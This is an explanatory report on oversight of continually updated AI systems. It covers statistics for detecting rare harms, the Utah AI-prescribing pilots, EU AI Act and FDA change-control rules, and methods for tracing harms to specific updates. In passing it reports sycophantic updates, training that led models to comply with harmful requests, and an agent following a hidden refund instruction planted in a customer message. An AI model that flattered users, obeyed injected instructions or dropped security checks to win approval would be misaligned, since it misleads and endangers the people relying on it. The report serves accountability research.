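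The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the checker recognises every harmful answer. If the checker misses half of them, the developer needs 60,000 trials to reach the same conclusion.

It takes far more data to find out whether an update has made a rare harm more common. If *p*₁ is the old rate and *p*₂ the new one, the number of interactions needed with each version is roughly

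*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, *n* is about 235,000 interactions with each version. The old version would produce about 24 harmful cases and the new one about 47. For a rise from 1 to 2 in 100, *n* is about 2,300.

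### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Even a very large replay can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by using the probability that the model would give a harmful answer to a prompt, rather than only recording whether a single answer is harmful. For a particular harmful text, they can calculate this probability directly from the model without generating the text. They then measure how the probability for the riskiest prompts grows as the number of prompts increases, and extend the trend.

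Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1 in 100 have at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, for prompts that are ten times rarer. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, it keeps shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold step. It would next fall to 2.67 and then to 1.78, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 would have about a 1 in 460 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1 in 60 chance. The developer would be warned even though every answer in the test was harmless.

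When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to detect a doubling. The forecasts depend on the ten riskiest prompts in the test, so an unusual sample can distort them. They also assume that users will write the same kinds of prompts after release. The models tested are now about two years old.

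Developers can also search for rare failures directly. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline. The baseline samples answers until it has found enough real examples, then trains a copy of the model on them. It helps little when failures are so rare that sampling hardly ever finds one.

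### How fast a loop can safely run

A loop that releases an update every five hours makes 144 releases in 30 days. If all of them are sound and each has to pass a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test will still stop about seven. Ten independent tests of this kind would together stop about 58. Engineers who see that many false alarms may start overriding them.

A stricter test, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would wrongly stop about one release every seven months, but it would need about 512,000 interactions with each version to detect the rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

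Few services could collect 235,000 conversations with a new version in five hours. Suppose a service has a million conversations a day and gives 5% of them to the new version. After five hours, the new version has had about 10,400 conversations. The developer would expect one harmful case among them at the old rate and two at the doubled rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reaching 235,000 conversations would take nearly five days.

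Cursor's Tab gets tens of millions of requests in each cycle, which is more than enough. But a request is useful for this purpose only if someone can tell whether it ended in harm, and the clinic's missing permission check would not show up in a single afternoon, however heavy the traffic.

Small changes can also add up. If each release made a harm 1% more common, no comparison with the previous release would detect it, but after 144 releases the rate would have more than quadrupled (1.01¹⁴⁴ ≈ 4.2). A developer can guard against this by keeping some users on an old checkpoint for a month and comparing them with everyone else. The comparison would show that the harm had become more common, but not which release caused it.

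How quickly a loop can safely run depends on the harm its mistakes could cause. A five-hour cycle is reasonable when mistakes are common, users see them at once and a rollback repairs most of the damage, as with a clumsy code suggestion. It is too fast for code that controls access to patients' records. The developer could still collect feedback on such code every day, but release updates that affect it only after a review, leaving time between releases to gather enough cases and learn how they turned out.

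### Loosening a permission after 100 patients

A pilot in Utah gives an AI a new permission in stages. In October 2026 the state allowed Nolla Health, a digital health company, to let its AI issue first prescriptions for acne. The pilot's results determine how closely physicians supervise the AI, so the loop can change what the AI may do without changing its model. The plan has three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement.

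For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case that involved a side effect or that the system passed to a clinician. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get written approval from the state. This resembles a pre-approved change plan, in which a regulator assesses changes before they are made.

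These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare harms. The table shows the chance that at least one patient in a group is harmed, at three possible rates of harm.

| True rate of harm | Among 100 patients | Among 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6%. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, describes the second stage as the next 500 or so patients. That would make about 600 in all and lower the limit only to 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

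The agreement target is also less precise than it looks. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Agreement measures only whether the AI chooses as physicians would, so it won't reveal a harm that physicians would also fail to foresee.

Fadul also points to more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand. A set that large could reveal fairly rare errors in choosing a treatment, but it could reveal side effects only if the company knew what had happened to patients who used the treatment the AI chose.

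The pilot's narrow scope probably protects patients more than the patient counts do. The AI handles mild to moderate acne in adults and passes anything beyond creams and other topical treatments to a clinician. Patients check in weekly and can message a physician at any time. Because the stakes are so low, 100 and then 500 patients may be a reasonable basis for loosening review, but a poor one for extending the permission to riskier drugs or to the patients aged 13 and over whom Fadul hopes to include one day.

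Reports of side effects become more important in the third stage, because a physician no longer sees every case. If a faulty prescription harms ten patients and none of them reports it, there is a 35% chance that the 10% sample misses all ten.

Permission to use an AI system is easier to withdraw than a weight update. Utah has an earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either the office or the company end the arrangement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its exemption from the normal rules. Doctronic must send monthly reports that include how often physicians agreed with the AI. It must also report any harm to a patient's health that it "becomes aware" was caused by a renewal.

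The state therefore depends on the company to notice harm, though patients can also complain to the office directly. Others may judge the risk differently. In April, the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Ending a pilot stops new prescriptions, but someone still has to contact patients already taking the medicine.

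## Deciding which learned changes need fresh approval

Utah's pilot changes how closely physicians supervise an AI. Regulators face a harder problem when the AI itself keeps changing, because approval covers the version that someone examined and a learning loop soon replaces it. If every update needed approval, a loop that releases 144 versions a month would need 144 approvals a month, but if none did, the approved version would soon be out of use.

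The EU and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have reached similar compromises. The developer describes in advance how it expects the system to change, and the initial assessment covers both that description and the first version of the system. Later changes that fit the description need no new approval.

### Which systems need an assessment

The EU's AI Act requires an assessment before release only for "high-risk" systems. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside safety check under EU law, such as many medical devices. Others are intended for purposes the Act lists in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit.

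A general coding assistant is on neither list, so the developer of the clinic's assistant could release the version that drops the permission check without a new assessment under these rules. OpenAI could have done the same with its flattering GPT-4o update. Whether a system is covered depends mainly on the purpose the provider (roughly, the developer) intends for it, so a harmful update to an unlisted system can be released without any assessment.

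The assessment, called a conformity assessment, checks that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of most systems on the list, including recruitment software, carry out the assessment themselves, without outside approval. Some biometric systems must be assessed by an outside body, and products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own safety laws. Amendments in July 2026 also affected Article 43, so providers should check the current wording.

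### Changes the provider foresaw

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

Article 43(4) makes an explicit exception for systems that keep learning. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, one of the explanatory statements that precede the Act's rules, adds that the first assessment must have covered the change.

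A provider can describe the data its loop will use, how it will retrain the model and the limits within which performance must stay, but not the exact weights the loop will produce next year. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, interprets the exception to mean that learning from users' feedback may need no new assessment, but only while the system stays within the limits set in the first risk assessment.

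Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". That description fits a loop that runs by itself better than yearly retraining by hand. The difference may not matter much, since the general definition of substantial modification also excludes changes the provider planned.

If a system keeps learning, Article 15(4) also requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. Recruitment software that wrongly screens out people with career breaks has the same problem as the bank that never lends to self-employed people. Recruiters could use a similar remedy by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the software rejected.

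### Changes to compliance or purpose

An unforeseen change isn't always substantial. CERRE takes a rule of thumb from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. A change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures. Even after a substantial change, the provider need not retest unaffected aspects of the system.

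Changes outside the model's weights can also count. CERRE's list of changes that might matter includes new system prompts, extra tools, altered safety filters and different human oversight. A provider that keeps the same model but starts letting it act without a person's consent could therefore be making a substantial modification.

Moving a system from one use on the Act's list to another probably counts as a change of purpose. It is less clear whether expanding its use within a single entry also counts, for example from hiring shop assistants to hiring for every job in the company.

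The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 allows such testing for high-risk systems, with safeguards that include a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE points out that an A/B test inside an existing service might count either as research or as a release of the modified system. If it counts as a release, the developer could need a new assessment before collecting the evidence the test was meant to provide.

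### When an operator becomes the provider

The party that makes a change may take on new duties. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways an operator or another company can become the provider of a high-risk system: putting its own name on the system, making a substantial modification to it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. That company then has to meet the provider's obligations, including the conformity assessment, and replaces the original provider for that particular system.

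The original provider must still help. Since July 2026, Article 25 has specified that this includes, where relevant, handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the party making the change to tell the original provider, so the company that knows the system best may never learn of the change. Article 25 does not determine who pays for any harm, because the EU's Product Liability Directive has its own test.

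An operator could cross the line without noticing. Suppose the clinic's personnel office asks a general assistant to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates. The assistant stores the staff's preferences in its memory and starts ranking candidates. CERRE discusses a similar case without the memory, and considers it unclear whether the employer has become the provider of a high-risk system. There is also no earlier assessment to compare the assistant with, because it did not need one as a general assistant.

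### The new dates and the missing guidelines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
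| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a provider has already put a type of system on the market by the relevant date, it can generally keep supplying that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For a learning system, the exemption can depend on whether retrained weights count as a change of design, which the regulation's explanation of the exemption doesn't settle. Some providers may therefore decide it is safer to stop improving a system.

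The European Commission must publish guidelines on substantial modification, but its *Article 96* page shows no deadline for them. The Commission planned to produce guidance on a broad range of issues during 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). The guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation when CERRE's paper appeared in June, and there was no sign of a published version by early December. The Commission did publish draft guidelines in May on which systems are high-risk, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

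### Routine retraining and a new underlying model

CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with several invented cases. In one, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department starts using the system to choose employees for promotion, adds attendance records and performance reviews, and has it analyse videos of candidates. CERRE thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them, which would make the retailer the provider.

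Routine retraining is harder to classify. In another version of the case, the department periodically retrains the model on the latest 12 months of applications. The purpose and type of data are the same, but the system may start to treat some demographic groups differently.

Suppose the first assessment allowed yearly retraining, provided that the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women differed by no more than 4 percentage points. A retrained version with a 3-point gap would need no new assessment. A version with a 7-point gap would fall outside the plan and probably count as a substantial modification. If the first assessment had not covered retraining at all, even the version with the 3-point gap might be open to challenge. The retailer could take on a software company's legal duties just by starting the retraining. It would also need records to show which version it had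 used, and the Act has separate rules on logging.

Small changes can add up over many releases, so a provider should measure them against the version it first assessed. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that these checks would add to providers' costs.

In another version, the vendor replaces the product's general-purpose model with a newer one, and the system's accuracy changes significantly. The vendor remains the provider, since the retailer has changed nothing. CERRE's answer again depends on which changes were foreseen in the first assessment. The exception for learning systems seems a poor fit, because replacing a model differs from letting it learn. A vendor that expects to change models every few months would do better to specify the tests any replacement must pass, including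 tests on the kinds of applicants its customers receive.

### One approved update upsets a hospital

Another of CERRE's cases involves a hospital with four connected AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications in the 30 days after surgery. System B uses that score to recommend doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and decide when patients can go home.

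A's vendor retrains it on data from a larger and more recent group of patients, making it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so the update alone is unlikely to be a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C tested their systems with A's old scores.

Suppose the old version of A overestimated the risk for some elderly patients, scoring them at 12% when their true risk was 8%. C uses its more sensitive alarm settings for anyone above 10%, so it used those settings for these patients. After the update, A correctly scores them at 8%, and C switches to less sensitive settings, which its vendor had hardly tested on patients like these. C may now be slower to detect when one of these patients is deteriorating, even though A has improved and C's software has not changed.

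CERRE concludes that it isn't obvious where the modification took place or who is responsible for it. The Act requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but the vendors of A and C may have no contract with each other. The hospital is best placed to test the whole chain. It could run last month's patient data through all four systems before accepting the update, if A's vendor gave it notice and kept the old version available in the meantime.

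### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

Different rules apply to companies that modify a general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) describes the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models).

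The guidelines use computation as an approximate measure. A company becomes the provider if its modification takes more than a third as much computation as training the original model did. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Most of these new providers do not need approval before release. Their main duties are to document the modification, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data they added.

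The rule suits one large round of training better than a learning loop. Suppose a company updates a model every five hours, each time using a thousandth of the original computation. No single update comes near the one-third threshold, but the total passes it after 334 updates, or about 70 days. The company should keep a running total in case a regulator decides to apply the threshold to cumulative computation.

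Training computation is also a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Writing to an agent's memory uses none, yet stored strategies alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### What an FDA change plan contains

In the US, a significant change to a medical device after release generally requires a new submission to the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A law passed in 2022 lets manufacturers get some changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the agency expects for AI devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report that the agency issued final guidance again in August 2025.

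A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often it may happen. It also specifies whether software will make the change automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way or each hospital's will adapt separately.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the new version, release it and inform users. It includes the results that the new version must achieve.
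- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It will consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex and suggests setting clear boundaries for them. Changes in the plan must keep the device within its intended use, and usually within the approved description of the patients and conditions it is for.

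One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that helps healthcare providers assess skin lesions. The plan lets the manufacturer extend the software to smartphones whose cameras meet set standards, if it performs as well as before. A version for patients would need a new submission because it would introduce risks that the plan did not address.

Later changes to a manufacturer's plan generally need authorisation too. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal.

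### A monitor that learns to raise fewer false alarms

Another of the FDA's examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart activity and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) falls no more than a set margin below the original device's.

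The FDA leaves the figures blank, but suppose the original device detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the lower limit is 88%. In the manufacturer's test, a retrained version detects 895 of 1,000 recorded emergencies, or 89.5%. Given the size of the test, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 87.6%, so the new version fails. If it detected the same proportion of 4,000 emergencies, the lowest plausible rate would be about 88.5%, and the new version would pass. If false alarms had also fallen significantly, the manufacturer could update the label, inform users and release the new version without a new submission.

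Each new version is compared with the original device, so repeated retraining cannot keep lowering the sensitivity by another 2 points. The FDA applies a similar rule when a company seeks clearance for a device by comparing it with one already on the market. The company must use the older device as it was before any changes made under that device's plan, unless the FDA has since cleared the changed version.

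Retraining can also produce an ability that nobody planned. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer discovers that the new model can predict instability before it begins, and wants to add this to the device's approved uses. Adding it requires a new submission, partly because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

A planned change can still need a new submission if the manufacturer does not follow the agreed method. For example, a company may retrain software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but have to use a different reference standard from the one in the plan. It must then make a new submission to the FDA.

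### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a change plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that for 72% of the plans, the researchers could find information on all four elements they were looking for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

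Dabek and colleagues think the low use of plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, but they do not know why more manufacturers don't use them. Some may not intend to retrain their models. These figures also end in 2025. By September 2026, the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, but that total does not show how many have a plan.

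### How the EU and US approaches differ

| | EU AI Act | FDA change plans |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | High-risk uses and products, including recruitment software and many medical devices | AI-enabled medical devices |
| Who assesses planned changes | Usually the provider for uses on the Act's list, and often an outside body for products | The FDA |
| Detail required | A description in the technical documentation, with guidelines still to come | A limited number of specific changes, each with a test |
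| Change of purpose | New assessment | New submission in most cases |
| When it applies | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Already in use, with the first plan authorised in 2023 |

The most important difference is who judges the plan. Under the EU's rules, a provider of recruitment software will write and assess its own list of expected changes, which gives it an incentive to make the list broad. CERRE describes the scope of the first assessment as a strategic choice, because it affects who pays for later reassessments. National authorities can challenge a provider's judgement, but usually only after the system is in use. The FDA can ask for revisions to a vague plan, or authorise the device without the plan. However, the FDA's approach offers no protection in areas such as hiring and lending, which the EU's rules cover.

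### How much a plan should allow

A broad plan lets a provider fix problems quickly. Suppose a hospital buys new sensors and its patient monitor begins to miss emergencies. If the plan covers retraining for new sensors, the manufacturer can release a corrected version as soon as it passes the tests. Otherwise, the hospital may have to switch the monitor off or keep using it despite the fault while the manufacturer waits for approval.

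CERRE also warns that defining substantial modification too broadly could discourage providers from improving their systems. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which might benefit from lenient rules, gave support or input to its work on the subject, though the author takes sole responsibility for the conclusions. The concern is reasonable, particularly when an unchanged system performs worse because the people or equipment around it have changed.

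But if a plan is broad enough to cover any change, approving it doesn't assess any particular change. If the plan lets a provider "retrain on user feedback to improve performance", almost every version the loop could produce will fit it. If the clinic's assistant had needed such a plan, the version without the permission check would have complied, because programmers accepted that version's suggestions more often.

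A better plan would let the provider choose when to retrain and which new data to use, but set strict limits on the results, always measured against the original version. The plan for the FDA's patient monitor works much like this. But if the retrained monitor caught as many emergencies and sounded the alarm 30 seconds later, a test that counted only detections and false alarms would not show the change.

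A plan should also make rollback easy, since someone has already assessed the earlier version. A provider that can restore that version immediately has less need for broad permission to release untested emergency fixes. Rollback would not help with the new sensors, because the earlier version was not trained for them. The plan should therefore explicitly cover retraining for new sensors and specify the tests the retrained system must pass.

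## Tracing a harm to the update that caused it

When the clinic discovers that strangers have read patients' files, it will want to know whether a recent update made its coding assistant leave out the permission check. Whether anyone can find out depends largely on what the developer and the clinic saved before the leak.

### The records an investigation needs

| Record | What nobody can establish without it |
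|---|---|
| The checkpoint that acted, and the one before it | Whether the update changed the behaviour |
| The memory contents at that moment | Whether a stored lesson produced the behaviour, rather than the weights |
| The system instructions and operating rules | Whether someone caused the harm by changing a prompt or a permission |
| The input, including files and tool results | What the system was responding to, which rules out any replay |
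| The feedback data behind the update | Which ratings or corrections taught the behaviour |
| The test results | What the developer knew, or could have known, at release |
| The name of whoever approved the release | Who made the decision, and on what information |

Every logged action also needs an exact version number. Cloud providers may change the checkpoint behind a model's name without announcing it, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out, so the name alone doesn't identify which version acted.

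*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) lists 12 requirements for tracing an agent's decision. One is a record of where each random choice came from, so that an investigator can change one step while keeping the randomness the same everywhere else. This takes no extra work if engineers design it in, but they cannot add it afterwards. Another is a shared identifier for each task, because different parties usually hold the records. The developer has the checkpoints and test results, while the clinic may have the only copy of the code its programmer was working on.

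### Replaying the case

With those records, an investigator can work through five steps:

1. Save the faulty version, its memory and its settings before rolling anything back.
2. Restore that version in isolation, with simulated tools, and give it the original input many times.
3. Do the same with the previous version, keeping everything else unchanged.
4. Change the memory and the system instructions, one at a time.
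5. Remove the suspect lessons, or retrain without the suspect data, and compare again.

A single replay proves little because models choose their words partly at random. Even when engineers set a model to always pick the most likely word, its answers can vary. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the arithmetic, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt with this setting produced 80 different answers. Special software made all 1,000 answers identical but cut the server's throughput by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). An investigator could accept the slowdown, but repeating one run exactly still wouldn't show how likely the behaviour was.

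Suppose the investigator replays the programmer's half-written code 100 times in each of four set-ups.

| Weights | Memory | Replays that left out the check |
|---|---|---|
| New version | As it was | 62 |
| New version | Empty | 58 |
| Previous version | As it was | 8 |
| Previous version | Empty | 7 |

The weight update made the omission much more likely, and the memory made little difference. With 100 replays, the true rate could plausibly be between 52% and 71% for the new version and between 4% and 15% for the old one, so chance does not explain the gap.

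The omission is harder to attribute if it appears only when the new weights and a particular lesson are both present. Removing either one would then prevent it, so each looks fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the Shapley value for a similar problem, averaging what each factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. If the two together raise the omission rate by 54 percentage points and neither has any effect alone, each is assigned 27 points.

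In a fast loop, the harm may have begun many versions ago. An investigator with 144 saved releases can find the one that introduced it in at most eight comparisons by testing the middle release, discarding the half that cannot contain the change, and repeating. This works only if the behaviour appeared at one release and stayed. At two bytes per weight, 144 copies of a model with 70 billion weights would take up about 20 terabytes, a modest amount for a company that trains such models.

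### Finding the step that mattered

An agent's task has many steps, and the agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that does the damage. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and then writes a polite confirmation.

Shah's method reruns the task many times from each step, letting the agent choose again from there. It takes the cause to be the last step at which choosing again still changes the outcome. The method found the right step in artificial tasks with known answers. AI judges that simply read the transcript picked the right step only about 14% of the time on a benchmark of real failures.

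Mahale compared Shah's rule, which finds the step where the outcome became unavoidable, with one that finds the step whose own action made the most difference. On an artificial four-step task, the two rules gave different steps in 52 of 60 runs. Both answers are defensible because they answer different questions, so investigators should state in their reports which question they are answering.

### Linking behaviour to training data

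Comparing checkpoints can show that an update caused a behaviour, but not which of its thousands of examples did. The most convincing test is to remove the suspect examples, retrain from the earlier checkpoint and see whether the behaviour goes away.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes how researchers traced a harmful behaviour in an open model, OLMo 2 7B, to its training data. The model had begun to comply with some harmful requests during one stage of training. The researchers compared its internal activity before and after that stage, and ranked 378,000 training examples by how closely they matched the change. Retraining without the top 30,000 reduced the harmful behaviour by 63%. Retraining without any examples from four of the 20 models that had generated the data reduced it by 84%.

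The same method failed on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer OLMo 3 7B abandoned correct answers under user pressure 12% of the time before one training stage and 32% afterwards. Removing 60,000 suspect examples did not undo this, because no small group of examples was responsible. The stage taught OLMo to prefer one model's answers to another's, and the preferred model was far more sycophantic. When the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the part of the data mainly responsible, and trained on that part alone, the rate was 0.6%. The cause was the developer's choice of the two models, although each example looked harmless.

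Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples that the tested methods scored highest worked no better than removing 10% at random. Refusals were the main exception. The methods did work on bad financial advice that the researchers had planted in the data, and the best one found 97% of it. The researchers used a cut-down version of the model's training. A reader who tried to repeat one baseline measurement got 69% instead of 29%, perhaps because the questions differed.

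Retraining is expensive, so many researchers use influence functions to estimate its result. The score of a training example *z* for an answer *q* is

∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*),

where L is the loss and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Roughly, the score is high if training on *z* would also make *q* more likely. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested such scores on small models trained with and without the sentences that taught a grammatical pattern or a fact. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average, but the share that contained the pattern itself ranged from 86% at best for one pattern to 30% at best for another. For facts, it was at most 35%. A search for what taught the model that Paris is the capital of France might mostly return sentences that mention only one of the two. The researchers warn that mistakes of this kind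 could lead to "unwarranted blame".

Harm is even harder to trace in live loops, because an example also influences the data for later rounds. *RL-IF* (2026) separates this "sampling effect" from the example's direct effect on the weights, and notes that earlier methods covered only effects within a single round.

Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used rewards to teach a small model to answer one nonsense word with another, so the responsible examples were known. Ranking training steps by how much they changed the weights, ignoring the behaviour, worked about as well as methods designed to find the cause. For individual examples, the results changed between training runs with identical settings. But in an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the responsible examples and retraining cut the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of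 random examples had no effect.

These scores are useful for deciding what to remove and retest, but they are weak evidence by themselves. A party to a dispute could also try several methods and present the one that suits its case, a risk that *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) acknowledges. In the clinic's case, an investigator could probably show that the update caused the omission, and perhaps that rewarding accepted suggestions caused it, but is unlikely to be able to trace it to a particular programmer's rejection.

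### How many cases an update explains

Sometimes the records are too poor for a replay, but the developer knows how often a harm occurred before and after the update. If the rate was *r*₀ before and *r*₁ after, the share of later cases in excess of the old rate is

(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *r*₁.

Suppose an update raises the rate of a harm from 1 to 4 in 10,000 answers. A million answers would then produce 400 cases instead of 100, so 300 of the 400 are excess. Without other information, the chance that the update caused any one case is three in four. If the rate rises only to 1.5 in 10,000, there are 150 cases, of which 50 are excess. The update has still harmed about 50 people, but the chance that it caused any one case is one in three. The update is more likely than not to have caused a given case only if it more than doubles the rate.

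This inference depends on several assumptions:

- **Nothing else changed.** If more people started asking risky questions that month, or the developer got better at detecting harm, some of the excess has another cause.
- **The rates are accurate.** With 10 cases in 100,000 answers before and 40 after, the rate could plausibly have risen by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 8, which puts the excess share between 50% and 88%. With 10 before and 15 after, it may not have risen at all.
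- **The update prevented no cases.** If it prevented 40 of the original 100 and caused 90 new ones, the total would again be 150, but the update would have caused 60% of them.
- **The cases are alike.** Suppose 60 of the 150 cases involved pages for staff, compared with 10 before the update, and the other 90 were of kinds just as common as before. Then five in six of the staff-page cases are excess, and none of the others are.

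A replay can provide evidence about one case. In the clinic's example, the new version left out the check in 62 of 100 replays of the same input, and the old version did so in 8 of 100. The excess share for that input is (62 − 8) / 62, or 87%, even if the update raised the rate among all users by only half. The figure applies to this case only if the programmer would have reached the same half-written code with the old version, which might have made different suggestions earlier.

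### Logs, monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records, but only for high-risk systems, which would not normally include the clinic's coding assistant.

| Duty | Who has it | How long | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | The system's lifetime | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Keep the logs it controls (Article 19) | Provider | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
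| Keep the logs it controls (Article 26) | Deployer | At least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitor the system after release (Article 72) | Provider | The system's lifetime | August 2026 |
| Report and investigate serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | After each incident | August 2026 |

The later dates apply to the postponed high-risk rules. Article 113, which sets the timetable, does not postpone Articles 72 and 73. Mahale therefore treats the duty to investigate as already in force, more than a year before anyone has to keep the logs. A provider might dispute this, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed.

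Logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and deployer, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Providers of other systems largely decide what to record. Mahale argues that a log could meet the Act's purposes without showing which step of an agent's work determined a decision. Technical documentation, which describes the system, must be kept for ten years, so it may be kept nine and a half years longer than the logs of what the system did.

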